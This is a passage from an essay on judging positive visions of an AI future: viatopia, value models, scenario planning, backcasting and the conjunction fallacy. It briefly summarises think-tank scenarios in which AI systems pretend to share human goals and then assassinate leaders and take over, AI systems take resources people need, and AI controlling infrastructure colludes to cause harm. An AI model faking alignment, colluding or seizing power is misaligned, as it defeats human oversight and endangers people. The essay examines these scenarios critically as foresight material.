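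Under this definition, a society with an even chance of the best feasible outcome and of extinction would count as a viatopia, because its expected value would be exactly 50. It would count even though a very low risk of catastrophe is one of MacAskill's own conditions. For people who doubt that the value of whole histories can be quantified, he offers a second definition, in which a viatopia has a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. That society would fail this test, and the second definition seems closer to what most people would want from a stopping place.

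### Why one mistake could spoil most of a future

"No Easy Eutopia", the second essay in the earlier series, argues in Brobin's summary that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. A simple model shows how that could be true. Score a future from 0 to 1 on each of several factors, such as how long it lasts, how many beings live in it and how well their lives go, and multiply the scores. With five factors at 0.8 each, the value is

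0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A society that does well on all five factors, scoring 0.8 on each, still loses about two-thirds of the possible value if the scores are multiplied. It would need about 0.87 on every factor to keep half. If the value were the average of the scores, it would keep 80%.

| Scores on the five factors | Value if the factors multiply | Value if they average |
|---|---|---|
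| 0.8 on all five | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 on four, 0.1 on one | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 on all five, once people correct the bad one | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 1 on four, 0 on one | 0 | 0.80 |

In More's *Utopia*, people work six hours a day, have good hospitals and mostly tolerate one another's religions, but they also keep slaves. A reader who averages these factors could call this a decent society with one terrible feature, while a reader who multiplies them might call it nearly worthless. Either way, a society permanently committed to More's design would still have slaves. The second and third rows of the table show that the power to change course brings a ninefold gain if the factors multiply and a gain of about a fifth if they average.

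This is a good argument against fixing an end state now, because an author can't tell which of today's moral beliefs deserves the 0.1. One candidate is the belief that AI systems can't suffer. If that belief is wrong and people create trillions of these systems, the mistake could matter more than everything they got right.

Whether to multiply depends on one's ethics. Total utilitarians do, because they judge a future by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, which is the number of beings times their average wellbeing. They would regard a world of ten billion contented people who never leave Earth as a tiny fraction of what was possible. Multiplication also suits anyone who thinks that the other goods depend on one good, for instance that happiness is worth nothing to people who have been deceived about their whole lives.

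Pluralists who think that knowledge, friendship and beauty are each good on their own can add up the value of each, so a society without art loses only the value of art. Losses are also mild for people who think that value has diminishing returns, so that once ten billion people live well, another ten billion add little. Everyday moral judgement is probably closer to this view. On such a view, a comfortable and fair society might already be near-best, and a much wider range of societies would qualify.

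Adding up the value of a society's parts keeps losses mild only if no part can fall far below zero. If four parts are worth 20 points each and the misery of the society's digital minds counts for minus 500, the total is minus 420. The product model, which multiplies the parts, is also easy to manipulate, because nobody knows how many factors there are and ten factors at 0.8 multiply to only about 0.11.

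A narrow target is also awkward for MacAskill. If More had little chance of hitting it, a society with only good debates and plenty of options may miss it too. That society can try more than once, but whether that is enough depends on how reliably people learn from failed attempts.

### Freely chosen communities

MacAskill says one could read Nozick's framework as a proposal for viatopia. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick lists people as different as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the actress Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubts that any one society would be best for all of them. He instead proposes many communities that each pursue their own vision. Anyone may leave, and no community may impose its vision on another. A community could even abolish private property among its members if they had chosen to join.

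Nozick contrasts designing a society with filtering, which means trying many societies and dropping the ones people don't want to live in. He thought people were far too complicated for anyone to design the best society in advance. MacAskill proposes a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future*, a "morally exploratory world" in which he expects free choice to let the best societies win out over time. The appeal of this idea is consistent with Karnofsky's survey, in which a utopia built on freedom did best.

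But people leave a community only over faults that they mind, and only if they can get out. More's citizens would have stayed, and the slaves had no choice. Farm animals, small children and perhaps AI systems that a company owns can't choose to leave either. A community could also grow because its members have many children, or because they hear little about life elsewhere. A commenter on the Forethought essay, identified only as Simon, suggested a similar evolutionary process and saw that somebody would have to set it up so that the societies that spread are the ones where people live well. So Nozick's framework needs a rule about who has the right to leave, and the different visions are likely to disagree about that rule.

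Cave also wants to describe conditions, but keeps the word "utopia". Cave's essay starts from the view that averting an apocalypse is not enough, and explores how AGI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing. That is close to MacAskill's project, and a humble utopian and a viatopian may differ mostly in vocabulary. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, describes its essays as conversation starters and not as Google's official view.

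### Whether the conditions are too vague

Simon also asked for a case in which viatopia and piecemeal engineering would recommend different actions, since piecemeal reformers also want peace, science and prosperity. Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia.

A fair reply to Mathers is that judging an intermediate state usually takes less knowledge than judging an end state. People don't have to know the meaning of life to see that a nuclear war would make it harder to find. But Mathers also noticed that the essay never mentions concentration of power or wealth, a large omission that suggests good conditions aren't so easy to list.

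Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay from the earlier series, fills this gap with more specific proposals. To keep options open, MacAskill would prevent autocracy after AGI, delay decisions about who governs space, make new global institutions explicitly temporary, and generally try to slow the "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities. Delaying decisions about space is a good answer to Simon, because a piecemeal reformer would be unlikely to prioritize it when nobody is suffering from either having or lacking a space policy. The temporary institutions are a weaker example, since Popper's fear of fixed plans leads to much the same advice.

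The conditions are less helpful when they conflict, because we can't choose between them without some idea of how much each one matters. When MacAskill asks whether to speed AI up or slow it down, abundance and science are reasons to speed up, and a low risk of catastrophe is a reason to slow down. He leans towards slowing the intelligence explosion, but he also says that some of his ideas for a better future might be in tension with reducing existential risk. For example, a global agency that has to win renewal every ten years is less likely to become tyrannical, but also less likely to keep a dangerous technology under control for fifty years.

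So the objection fails for space policy but mostly holds for the hardest decisions about AI. MacAskill promised in January that later essays would discuss what a viatopia might concretely look like, and the most useful thing he could add there is how much weight each condition should get.

Tristan Katz, another commenter, objected to offering any positive vision of this transition. Katz thinks the priority is to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe, and that any such vision should carry an explicit warning to that effect. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because MacAskill would also slow things down, but someone who read only the January essay could easily miss that.

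### Whether keeping options open is neutral

*Why viatopia is important* quotes an earlier description of viatopia by MacAskill, which includes a society where "many different moral points of view can flourish". People who are already confident that their moral view is right have less reason to want this. Someone who believes that God has revealed how to live may see no point in another century of debate. Someone who thinks that killing animals for food is a grave wrong would like to end it permanently, and almost everybody feels that way about slavery.

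Even a teenager can't keep every option open. A child who might become a concert violinist has to start practising long before knowing whether that life is right for them, and practice takes time from other pursuits. Waiting also harms some members of a society, because those who die while it is still reflecting on what future it wants never see the result.

MacAskill can accept some of this. He wants viatopian structures that are hard to overturn, so he is already willing to close off a few futures. A natural rule would be to close an option only when leaving it open would take options away from others. That rule excludes dictatorship and slavery. Whether it excludes slaughterhouses depends on whether an animal's options count, so people would have to answer one of the disputed moral questions before applying it.

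A reader of the newsletter went further than MacAskill and proposed viatopia "all the way down", a society that never finally decides how it should live. This protects people from committing to a mistake that looked like an excellent idea, but not from what they lose by waiting.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the comments on the Forethought essay. MacAskill wants better arguments to win, but people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai doubts that most people have the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and suspects that AI will make this worse, or at least won't improve it enough. Dai also thinks that people often adopt moral views to gain status, and would lose status by admitting it. Solving these problems would seem to require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough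 for everyone to accept.

Scientists made progress for centuries without agreeing on what makes a theory good, and a society could likewise improve its values without universal agreement or a finished account of how to do it. But scientists had experiments, and in Popper's view no experiment can settle what kind of society to aim for. If two AI systems each produced a brilliant case, one for creating as many happy beings as possible and one for leaving most of the galaxy empty, it isn't clear what a deliberating public could do except vote. On the product model, a wrong vote could lose nearly all of the future's potential value, so Dai's objection is most serious for the people who find viatopia most attractive.

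### Whether well-regulated markets would do

MacAskill doesn't want to leave the future to markets and geopolitics, but Simon replied that markets might be the best route to a viatopia. In Simon's view, nobody has to define the best future, because it emerges from what people buy and sell. Governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating, and would tax activities that harm third parties, with the tax equal to the harm. Simon cited the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which describe what competitive markets achieve when there are no market failures.

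Ord answered that the theorems guarantee less than this. The first shows that such markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but that outcome can still be terrible. If one person owns everything and eight billion have nothing, any transfer to the eight billion makes the owner worse off, so the outcome meets the condition. The second theorem shows that markets can reach any outcome of this kind, including the best one, if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. As Ord pointed out, the good outcome may then be due mostly to the redistribution.

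Simon agreed that redistribution mattered and restated the proposal as the hypothesis that competitive markets, rules against market failures, and taxes and transfers to share the gains might be enough. Societies already have institutions for all of these. The hypothesis is a sensible place to start and more definite than anything on MacAskill's list. As Simon said, it would also count as one kind of viatopia, so it is an alternative to the long reflection, not to describing good conditions.

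Markets would not remove the need for moral reflection, however. People with more money have more influence on what gets made, and animals and future generations can't buy anything. A government could correct for this with taxes on harm, but it would first have to decide what counts as harm. If a company deletes a million AI systems to save electricity, the right tax might be zero or enormous, and the government can't determine which from the price of electricity.

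## How scenario planners judge a picture of the future

Scenario planners think nobody should judge one picture of the future alone, however attractive or frightening it is, because a reader can't tell which parts would happen anyway and which depend on the author's assumptions. They consider several possible futures and plan for each. For example, a government that has to tax the deletion of AI systems can't wait until philosophers agree on whether those systems suffer. It can work out what it would do in either case, and look for a tax that it wouldn't badly regret if it guessed wrong.

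Discussions of AI often focus only on utopia and catastrophe. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) calls this "the half pipe of doom", a phrase borrowed from the biologist Drew Endy. Avin surveyed the available methods, from novels to expert surveys, and found none that reliably predicts the future of AI. Workshops, scenarios and role-playing exercises may be the most promising, Avin suggests, provided that they are realistic and draw on data.

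### How Shell's planners used a good future

Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), a pair of Harvard Business Review articles, is the classic account of scenario planning. Wack directed the study of the business environment at the oil company Shell from 1971 to 1981.

In Shell's first attempts at scenarios, planners in France combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's control of the oil market, into four stories. Managers learned little from these that they didn't already know. Wack concluded that planners first have to separate what is already determined from what is still uncertain. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, we can predict that its effects will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that.

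To find what they could already predict, the planners looked at what each oil-exporting country wanted. Iran was on course to pump more oil than it discovered, so it would soon have more to gain from higher prices than from higher production. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but couldn't usefully spend the money that full production would bring. No exporter had both enough oil and enough use for the income to supply as much as rich countries expected to burn. A disruption was coming, though the planners were still unsure when it would arrive and how governments would react.

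In September 1972, Shell's planners showed the company's top managers six futures. Three had an oil shortage around 1975, and the other three had enough energy. Pierre Wack, one of the planners, called one of the futures without a shortage the "three-miracles" scenario because it required three unlikely things. First, explorers would have to find enough oil in every region at once. Shell's own staff put the chance at 30% for each region, so the chance for three independent regions was 0.3³, or less than 3%. Second, the exporting countries would have to drain their reserves to suit their customers and leave the proceeds in banks while inflation reduced their value. Third, there could be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand, because there would be no spare capacity.

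Anyone can test a good future as Shell's planners did, by listing what would have to go right and asking whether they believe it will. But the planners wrote their good future to discredit it. A fairer test would use the most plausible good future anyone could write, since the failure of a weak one is little evidence against the others.

The managers were impressed, but no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the warning. Wack decided that scenarios are worthless unless they change how the people in charge think the world works. For the 1973 version, which came before the oil embargo began that October, his team dropped the comfortable futures and told each part of the company what the shortage would mean for it. The refiners, for example, learned that they were about to become a low-growth industry. The team also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shortage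 came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

Wack opens the second article with a futurist who had presented six scenarios and wanted his opinion. Wack said the work was beautifully written. When pressed, he called it "impenetrable", because managers who heard it wouldn't know what to do.

Suppose a health ministry is considering building a 400-bed cancer hospital to last forty years. Everyone who will be 70 in 2036 is already about 60, so the ministry knows roughly how many old people it will have to look after. It doesn't know whether AI will cut cancer by 95%, as Amodei thinks possible. A minister might build nothing after reading only Amodei, or all 400 beds after reading only his critics. Taking both seriously, the minister could build 200 beds, in wards that would also suit other patients, and buy enough land for 200 more. That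 hospital will turn out too big or too small, but either mistake will be fairly cheap to correct.

The ministry never had to decide which future was more likely, but this approach only works when hedging is cheap. If the half-sized hospital cost almost as much as the full one, the ministry would need to know whether the chance of a cure was closer to 5% or 50%, and scenarios without probabilities couldn't provide that estimate.

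*Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019), a page by the consultancy Rohrbeck Heger, quotes Wack as saying that scenarios help people discover options they hadn't known about as well as spot dangers, and that discovering options matters more in the long run. A positive vision could help in this way even if the reader doubts that it will come true.

### Working backwards

Wack started from the present, but someone who already has a good future in mind can start there and work backwards. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, proposed this method, called backcasting, for energy policy in 1982. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) extended it to changes over 20 to 100 years, mainly in a country's environment and development. Over such long periods, a forecast of present trends is of limited help to a government, because it may want to change those trends.

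The analyst begins by turning objectives into measurable targets, then describes the present system and the things outside the planner's control, such as world population. Next, the analyst looks for a path from the present to the targets and checks its side effects on the economy and the environment. If these are unacceptable, the targets have to change.

Suppose an invented vision says that nobody dies of tuberculosis in 2040 because forty governments bought out the patent on a new drug in 2033. Governments would be unlikely to buy a drug that regulators had not approved, so approval has to come by 2032. If trials take six years, the first volunteers must take the drug in 2026, but in this example nobody has designed it yet. The author could move the end of tuberculosis deaths to the late 2040s, explain how trials might get shorter, or have governments promise the money in advance, as five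 governments and the Gates Foundation did in 2009 for pneumococcal vaccines.

Backcasting, or working backwards from an imagined future to the present, can expose an impossible date that a reader of the finished story would probably miss. It can't show that anyone will take the steps required, and the author can always add another helpful step, such as a treaty.

### Ruling out combinations

A picture of the future can also fail because its parts are inconsistent with each other. Planners check for this by listing the main uncertainties, writing out every combination of possible outcomes and deleting the ones that make no sense. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used this method to write the scenarios in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

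The Centre for Future Generations has published its method. The team listed 25 factors, cut them to nine, and phrased each as a yes-or-no question. Nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers, too many to judge one at a time, so the team looked at pairs and triplets of answers. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the sets, or 128.

The grid below uses three of the nine questions: whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage, and whether both have joined a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models.

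| AI speeds up AI research | State-backed race | Binding agreement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Possible |
| No | No | Yes | Possible |
| No | Yes | No | Ruled out: too little to race for |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ruled out on both grounds |
| Yes | No | No | Possible |
| Yes | No | Yes | Possible |
| Yes | Yes | No | Possible |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ruled out: the agreement forbids the race |

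Five of the eight combinations remain. The rule against racing without automated research comes from the Centre, and the rule against racing under an agreement is added here for illustration.

Both rules in the check depend on judgement, not just logic. One rests on the Centre's view that AI would probably not become urgent enough for a national race unless automated research promised explosive gains. But the United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon without expecting explosive gains, and governments might race for better weapons or for prestige. The other rule assumes that countries keep their promises, but the Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Critics can see each judgement and argue with it, which is much harder with a story written without such a check.

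Yes-or-no answers can also hide a possibility. One of the Centre's nine questions, labelled as a narrow American lead, is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The right answer is unclear if the Chinese developer is ahead.

The team dropped some combinations for a different reason. It left out a world in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is sensible if the aim is to prepare governments for trouble, but it also removed a fairly good future that had not failed any test.

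### Ten criteria for a vision

A good vision needs more than consistency. The sustainability researchers Arnim Wiek and David Iwaniec reviewed the literature on visions in 2014 and drew up ten criteria. As Glessmer (2026) explains, these fall into three groups: whether the vision aims at the right things, whether it is well constructed, and whether it could help bring about change. The table lists two criteria from the first group, then four from the second and four from the third.

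| Criterion | What it asks for | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visionary | A desirable future well beyond the present | Partly, since people disagree about what is desirable |
| Sustainable | Agreement with principles of sustainability | Yes, once the author states the principles |
| Systemic | An account of how the parts work together | Yes, from the text |
| Coherent | Goals that don't contradict one another | Yes, from the text |
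| Plausible | Support from evidence, such as pilot projects | Yes, with help from specialists |
| Tangible | Clear and detailed goals | Yes, from the text |
| Relevant | A focus on people, their roles and their responsibilities | Yes, from the text |
| Nuanced | Priorities among the goals | Yes, from the text |
| Motivational | The power to inspire people to act | Only by studying readers |
| Shared | Enough agreement among the people concerned | Only by asking them |

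A reader who has only the text can therefore check half of the list. MacAskill's conditions for a viatopia do poorly on nuance because he doesn't rank them. Amodei's vision is tangible about cancer, but much less so about who would provide an income for people without work.

The criteria are harder to satisfy together than one by one. A vision that everybody shares is unlikely to be very bold, and an author who adds detail to make a vision tangible also makes it less probable, by the conjunction rule. Leuphana (2020), a German university, interprets "shared" usefully in its handout on the criteria, asking authors to identify possible conflicts of interest as well as common ground. This suits AI, because a vision that pleased both the owners of the machines and the people those machines replaced would probably be very vague.

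Glessmer points out that a vision doesn't necessarily include a way of getting there, so a text could do well on most of the criteria and still fail the last of Wright's three tests, whether anyone could achieve the vision. Sustainability is the principle of one research field, so an author writing about AI would have to add other principles, such as keeping the systems under human control, and defend them.

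Few people seem to have met the whole standard in practice. Iwaniec (2013) found in *Crafting Sustainability Visions* that existing methods followed some of the guidelines for making visions but none followed all. He designed a new method and tried it in Phoenix, Arizona, where residents proposed ideas for the city's long-term plan. Planners, researchers and other interested people then met at City Hall and used game boards to work out how the ideas would affect one another. A city is small enough to consult people this way, but nobody has yet found a comparable group to consult about a future that would affect everyone on Earth.

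### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Scenario planners claim a lot for their method but until recently had tested it very little. Two early experiments, both on students, gave opposite results on whether scenarios make people more or less confident in their judgements.

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) ran an experiment on framing bias with 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently, for example as a 90% chance of survival instead of a 10% chance of death. Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just worked through an elaborate method may feel that they decided well whether or not they did.

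In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, researchers compared the choices executives made before and after a scenario workshop. Many changed their choices dramatically, usually towards more flexible options and long-term value, but their confidence stayed the same. This is a little worrying, because someone who has just seen several different futures and reversed a decision might be expected to feel less sure. The researchers acknowledge that they studied a single use of scenarios, so the results don't show whether regular practice makes people better at long-term decisions.

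*Overcoming strategic persistence* comes closer to measuring results. It used a business game in which players had to change course to succeed after a working strategy stopped working. Analysing several scenarios helped players switch, mainly because they came to believe in a new strategy, though the effect depended on their earlier performance. However, a game's designers know which strategy will win, and nobody knows which strategy will succeed with AI.

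In an enthusiastic recent review, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) cite research in which scenarios led to more flexible strategies, more thinking about whole systems and more trust among participants. All six specialise in the method, which is a reason for some caution, but they also report how it goes wrong. One study examined the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies. Most gave few details of how they had built the scenarios or what they had assumed, which left room for them to pick favourable futures. An author can use several scenarios and still choose only ones that favour the same plan.

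The review also describes scenario planning at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005 and a team wrote three futures. In one of them, the centre would link NASA with private companies and foreign partners. Many leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic, and in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre stayed dominant. But the idea of linking partners persisted. The centre later formed alliances with industry, and private spacecraft have carried NASA's astronauts since 2020.

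Shell's scenarios are weak evidence that planners can predict events like the oil crisis, because its six futures ranged from severe shortage to plenty and one of them was likely to resemble whatever happened. Planners rarely claim accuracy. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's kind of scenario planning was never really about prediction. Good foresight didn't always lead to action either. According to strategy+business, Shell often seemed to ignore its own scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, think that Shell's later scenarios had far more effect because senior leaders took charge of them, even if they were less farsighted than the early ones.

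None of these experiments measured whether using scenarios made people better at predicting real events. Researchers could test that by having half of a group of forecasters write scenarios first, then scoring everyone's forecasts. The evidence so far supports using scenarios to loosen fixed opinions and test plans, but it gives no reason to think a future is more likely because a scenario team described it.

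### What AI projects did with their good futures

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* organises five scenarios by whether AI that does AI research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and by whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two endings, so readers can compare ten futures. The Centre gives no probabilities.

In the "Plateau" scenario, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes one last huge attempt in 2027 to train a better model. In the good ending, "A bright winter", the attempt disappoints and AI shares collapse. Slower progress gives people time to adapt. Doctors learn to double-check what AI recommends, and by 2029 cheap AI tools are an ordinary part of life. In the bad ending, the attempt succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers use versions without safeguards to attack shops and town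 governments.

Nobody in the story chooses between these endings, which depend on whether a training method happens to work. The good one therefore relies on the kind of luck that a commenter on the Future of Life Institute's contest called "easy mode". The problem is worse in the "Take-off" scenario. Before its endings split, FrontierAI's executives dismiss researchers who suspect that AI systems are only pretending to share human goals. In one ending the systems make people healthier and richer, while in the other they have dozens of leaders assassinated within a day and take over. The two endings show very well how much is at stake, but a reader could conclude that ignoring the researchers was a reasonable bet.

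The Centre acknowledges that people lose something in the good ending, "The cognitive revolution". Many withdraw from politics because they no longer understand the world. Some AI systems have come to like hard mathematics and occasionally use resources that people need. By 2032 there is general agreement to slow down and decide what future is worth having, much like the long reflection MacAskill and Ord proposed. The economics is much less detailed. Most countries introduce a basic income, but the story doesn't explain who pays for it or why they agree to. The team says it deliberately left out much of the detail about daily life and particular industries.

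*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties into five scenarios. None of them includes any government intervention, because officials are meant to add their own policies and see how they perform. In at least one scenario, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, AI systems control important infrastructure and could work together to cause severe harm. Leaving out intervention is good for testing a policy, but it means the set can't contain a good future that good policy brought about, which is the kind most positive visions describe.

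The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest required every entry to end well. Its rules were demanding by Wiek and Iwaniec's standards, since the compulsory timeline made each world tangible. But each entrant needed to write only one world, and without a version in which something went wrong, readers couldn't easily see which events in the timeline mattered.

The Future of Life Institute's later project, *Tomorrow's AI*, is closer to what planners recommend. It is an interactive website with 13 scenarios, some better than today's world and some worse, and readers decide for themselves which ones humanity should pursue. The institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* dates the project to August 2025. But 13 scenarios may be too many to hold in mind. Wack later wrote of Shell's 1972 set that "six are far too many".

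*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that used backcasting to explore openness in AI, meaning how far developers should let others see, use and change their systems. Seventy-five people registered, just over half of them academics and about 15% from industry. In groups of seven to nine, participants pictured the world they wanted to live in ten years later, then worked out what actions and research would lead to it. The organisers didn't aim for consensus because they thought it would silence minority views.

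People largely agreed that they wanted shared prosperity, democratic control of AI, strong communities, control over their own data and a healthy environment. This fits Karnofsky's finding that single features of a good world are much more popular than complete utopias. Conflicts appeared once the groups turned to action. Their proposals implied different answers on whether openness is valuable in itself or only as a means, whether to open up more systems or help more people use the ones already open, whether the law should always require openness, and whether openness achieves much without good governance.

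The organisers found these conflicts mostly by comparing written proposals rather than watching people argue, so it's hard to know how strongly anyone held each view. They also arranged the actions by theme rather than by date, which omits much of what Robinson's method is meant to do. Still, the exercise revealed a disagreement that the shared vision had hidden. Some proposals would force companies to open their models, while others would limit openness where it could do harm. Both fitted the same picture of shared prosperity, but a parliament would have to choose between them if a model could help someone design a virus.

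## Whether detail makes a vision more or less credible

The workshop's detailed proposals revealed disagreements that its shared vision had hidden, which supports Amodei's view that a concrete vision does more for discussion than a hedged one. A detailed story can be useful to argue about even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The main danger is that readers will take the detail as a sign that the story is more likely.

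### The conjunction rule

The chance that two things are both true can never be higher than the chance that one of them is. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

because P(B given A) can't be more than 1. If there is a 30% chance that somebody cures a certain cancer by 2040, and a 50% chance that such a cure would be a pill, then the chance of a cure in pill form is 15%. The rule doesn't require the two events to be independent. Even a detail that is 99% certain lowers the total slightly.

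Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people recognise that adding a detail to a description cannot make it more probable. They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They think people judge probability by how well a description fits their picture of Linda, and a feminist bank teller fits it better than a bank teller.

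Rewording the question and training in statistics reduced the mistake but didn't eliminate it. Asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% of a new group still chose the feminist bank teller. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated how likely each statement was, 36% still rated that one higher. Doctors made the same mistake about medicine. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 of them to rank how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms, along with similar problems. In direct comparisons, an average of 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

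The details in positive visions are mostly causes rather than personality traits, and causes have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the question was about the age of another, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. The students seem to have been responding to the link between age and heart attacks.

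In July 1982, the two psychologists asked similar questions of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

| Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
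|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Diplomatic break: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and diplomatic break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in American oil use: 0.22% | Sharp rise in oil prices and 30% fall in use: 0.36% |
| 245 students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Earthquake in California that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

The forecasters, many of whom had used scenarios in their work, gave the more detailed diplomatic story more than three times the probability of the simpler one. The figures are geometric means, which stop a few very high guesses from dominating the average.

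Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but that they were a misleading way to estimate its probability. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies this warning to futurists, and suggests counting the details a favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

### Other explanations of the experiments

Some of the students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the phrase to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters could not have made this mistake, because each of them saw only one of the two statements.

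But that design allows another explanation. The statement about Poland reminded one group of a way relations could break down, which the other group may never have thought of. Learning of a new way something could happen is a good reason to think it more likely. If so, the 0.14% average, from people who hadn't thought of Poland, may have been a worse mistake than the 0.47%. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth.

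Other psychologists attribute these answers to the word "probable", which in ordinary speech can also mean believable. Calling the fuller description of Linda more believable doesn't break a law of probability. People make far fewer of these errors when asked for numbers, such as how many women out of 100 like Linda are bank tellers. These critics think numbers make the question clearer, while Tversky and Kahneman think they make it easier to see that one group contains the other. Under either explanation, an author who wants readers to judge a vision correctly should express the chances as numbers.

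Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group tended to expect the result it had imagined. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who pictured familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who had to picture obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description.

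How easily readers can picture a future is weak evidence of whether it will happen. They may overestimate the likelihood of a scene that is easy to picture, such as a village nurse handing out pills, and underestimate that of a sublime utopia, which is hard to picture.

### Keeping detail honest

An author can keep a detail like the nurse and still be honest about the odds by separating the claims the argument depends on from those that only illustrate it. One test is to change a detail and see whether the conclusion still holds. The nurse could work in Zambia instead of Malawi without changing anything else, but if nobody pays for the pills, poor patients won't get them and the vision fails.

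Suppose the author claims that by 2050 tuberculosis will kill at least 90% fewer people than it does now. (The probabilities here are invented.) The main route has three steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded:

- a short and effective drug treatment wins approval in time: 50%
- somebody pays for it in poor countries: 60%
- clinics find and treat enough patients: 70%.

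The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%. The 60% for payment combines three ways it could happen: governments buy out the patent (15%), foundations and governments promise the money in advance (25%), or the company licenses cheap copies (20%). The author also thinks that if no drug wins approval, there is a 20% chance that a vaccine reduces deaths by as much. That adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percentage points.

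| What the author claims | Chance |
|---|---|
| Deaths fall by 90%, through the drug or the vaccine | 31% |
| Deaths fall by 90% through the drug, whoever pays | 21% |
| Deaths fall by 90% through the drug, and governments buy out the patent | 5% |
| The same, and exactly forty governments do it in 2041 (true of one buyout in fifty) | 0.1% |

The last story is the most vivid, but the first is about 300 times as likely. It would be unfair to dismiss the vision because the last story has only a 0.1% chance, since the vision would work just as well with thirty-nine governments as with forty. The author should defend the first story, which has a 31% chance and covers a range of outcomes, and present the story of the forty governments as one example.

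Adding a detail to a route can only lower the probability of the story, but adding another route raises the probability of the outcome. An author who describes the vaccine as well as the drug therefore makes a safer claim, despite writing more. Spelling out the steps also lets critics dispute a specific one. For example, an expert on health systems who thinks clinics have only a 35% chance of finding enough patients would halve the drug route's 21% probability and leave the other estimates unchanged.

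Detail can also help people learn from a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) found claims about the future often frustratingly vague, so they tried to make *AI 2027* as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. They planned to check which details came true, estimate how fast events were moving compared with the story, and adjust their forecasts.

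### Amodei's powerful AI compared with AI in late 2026

In October 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He listed enough of its properties to allow a fairly thorough check in early December 2026.

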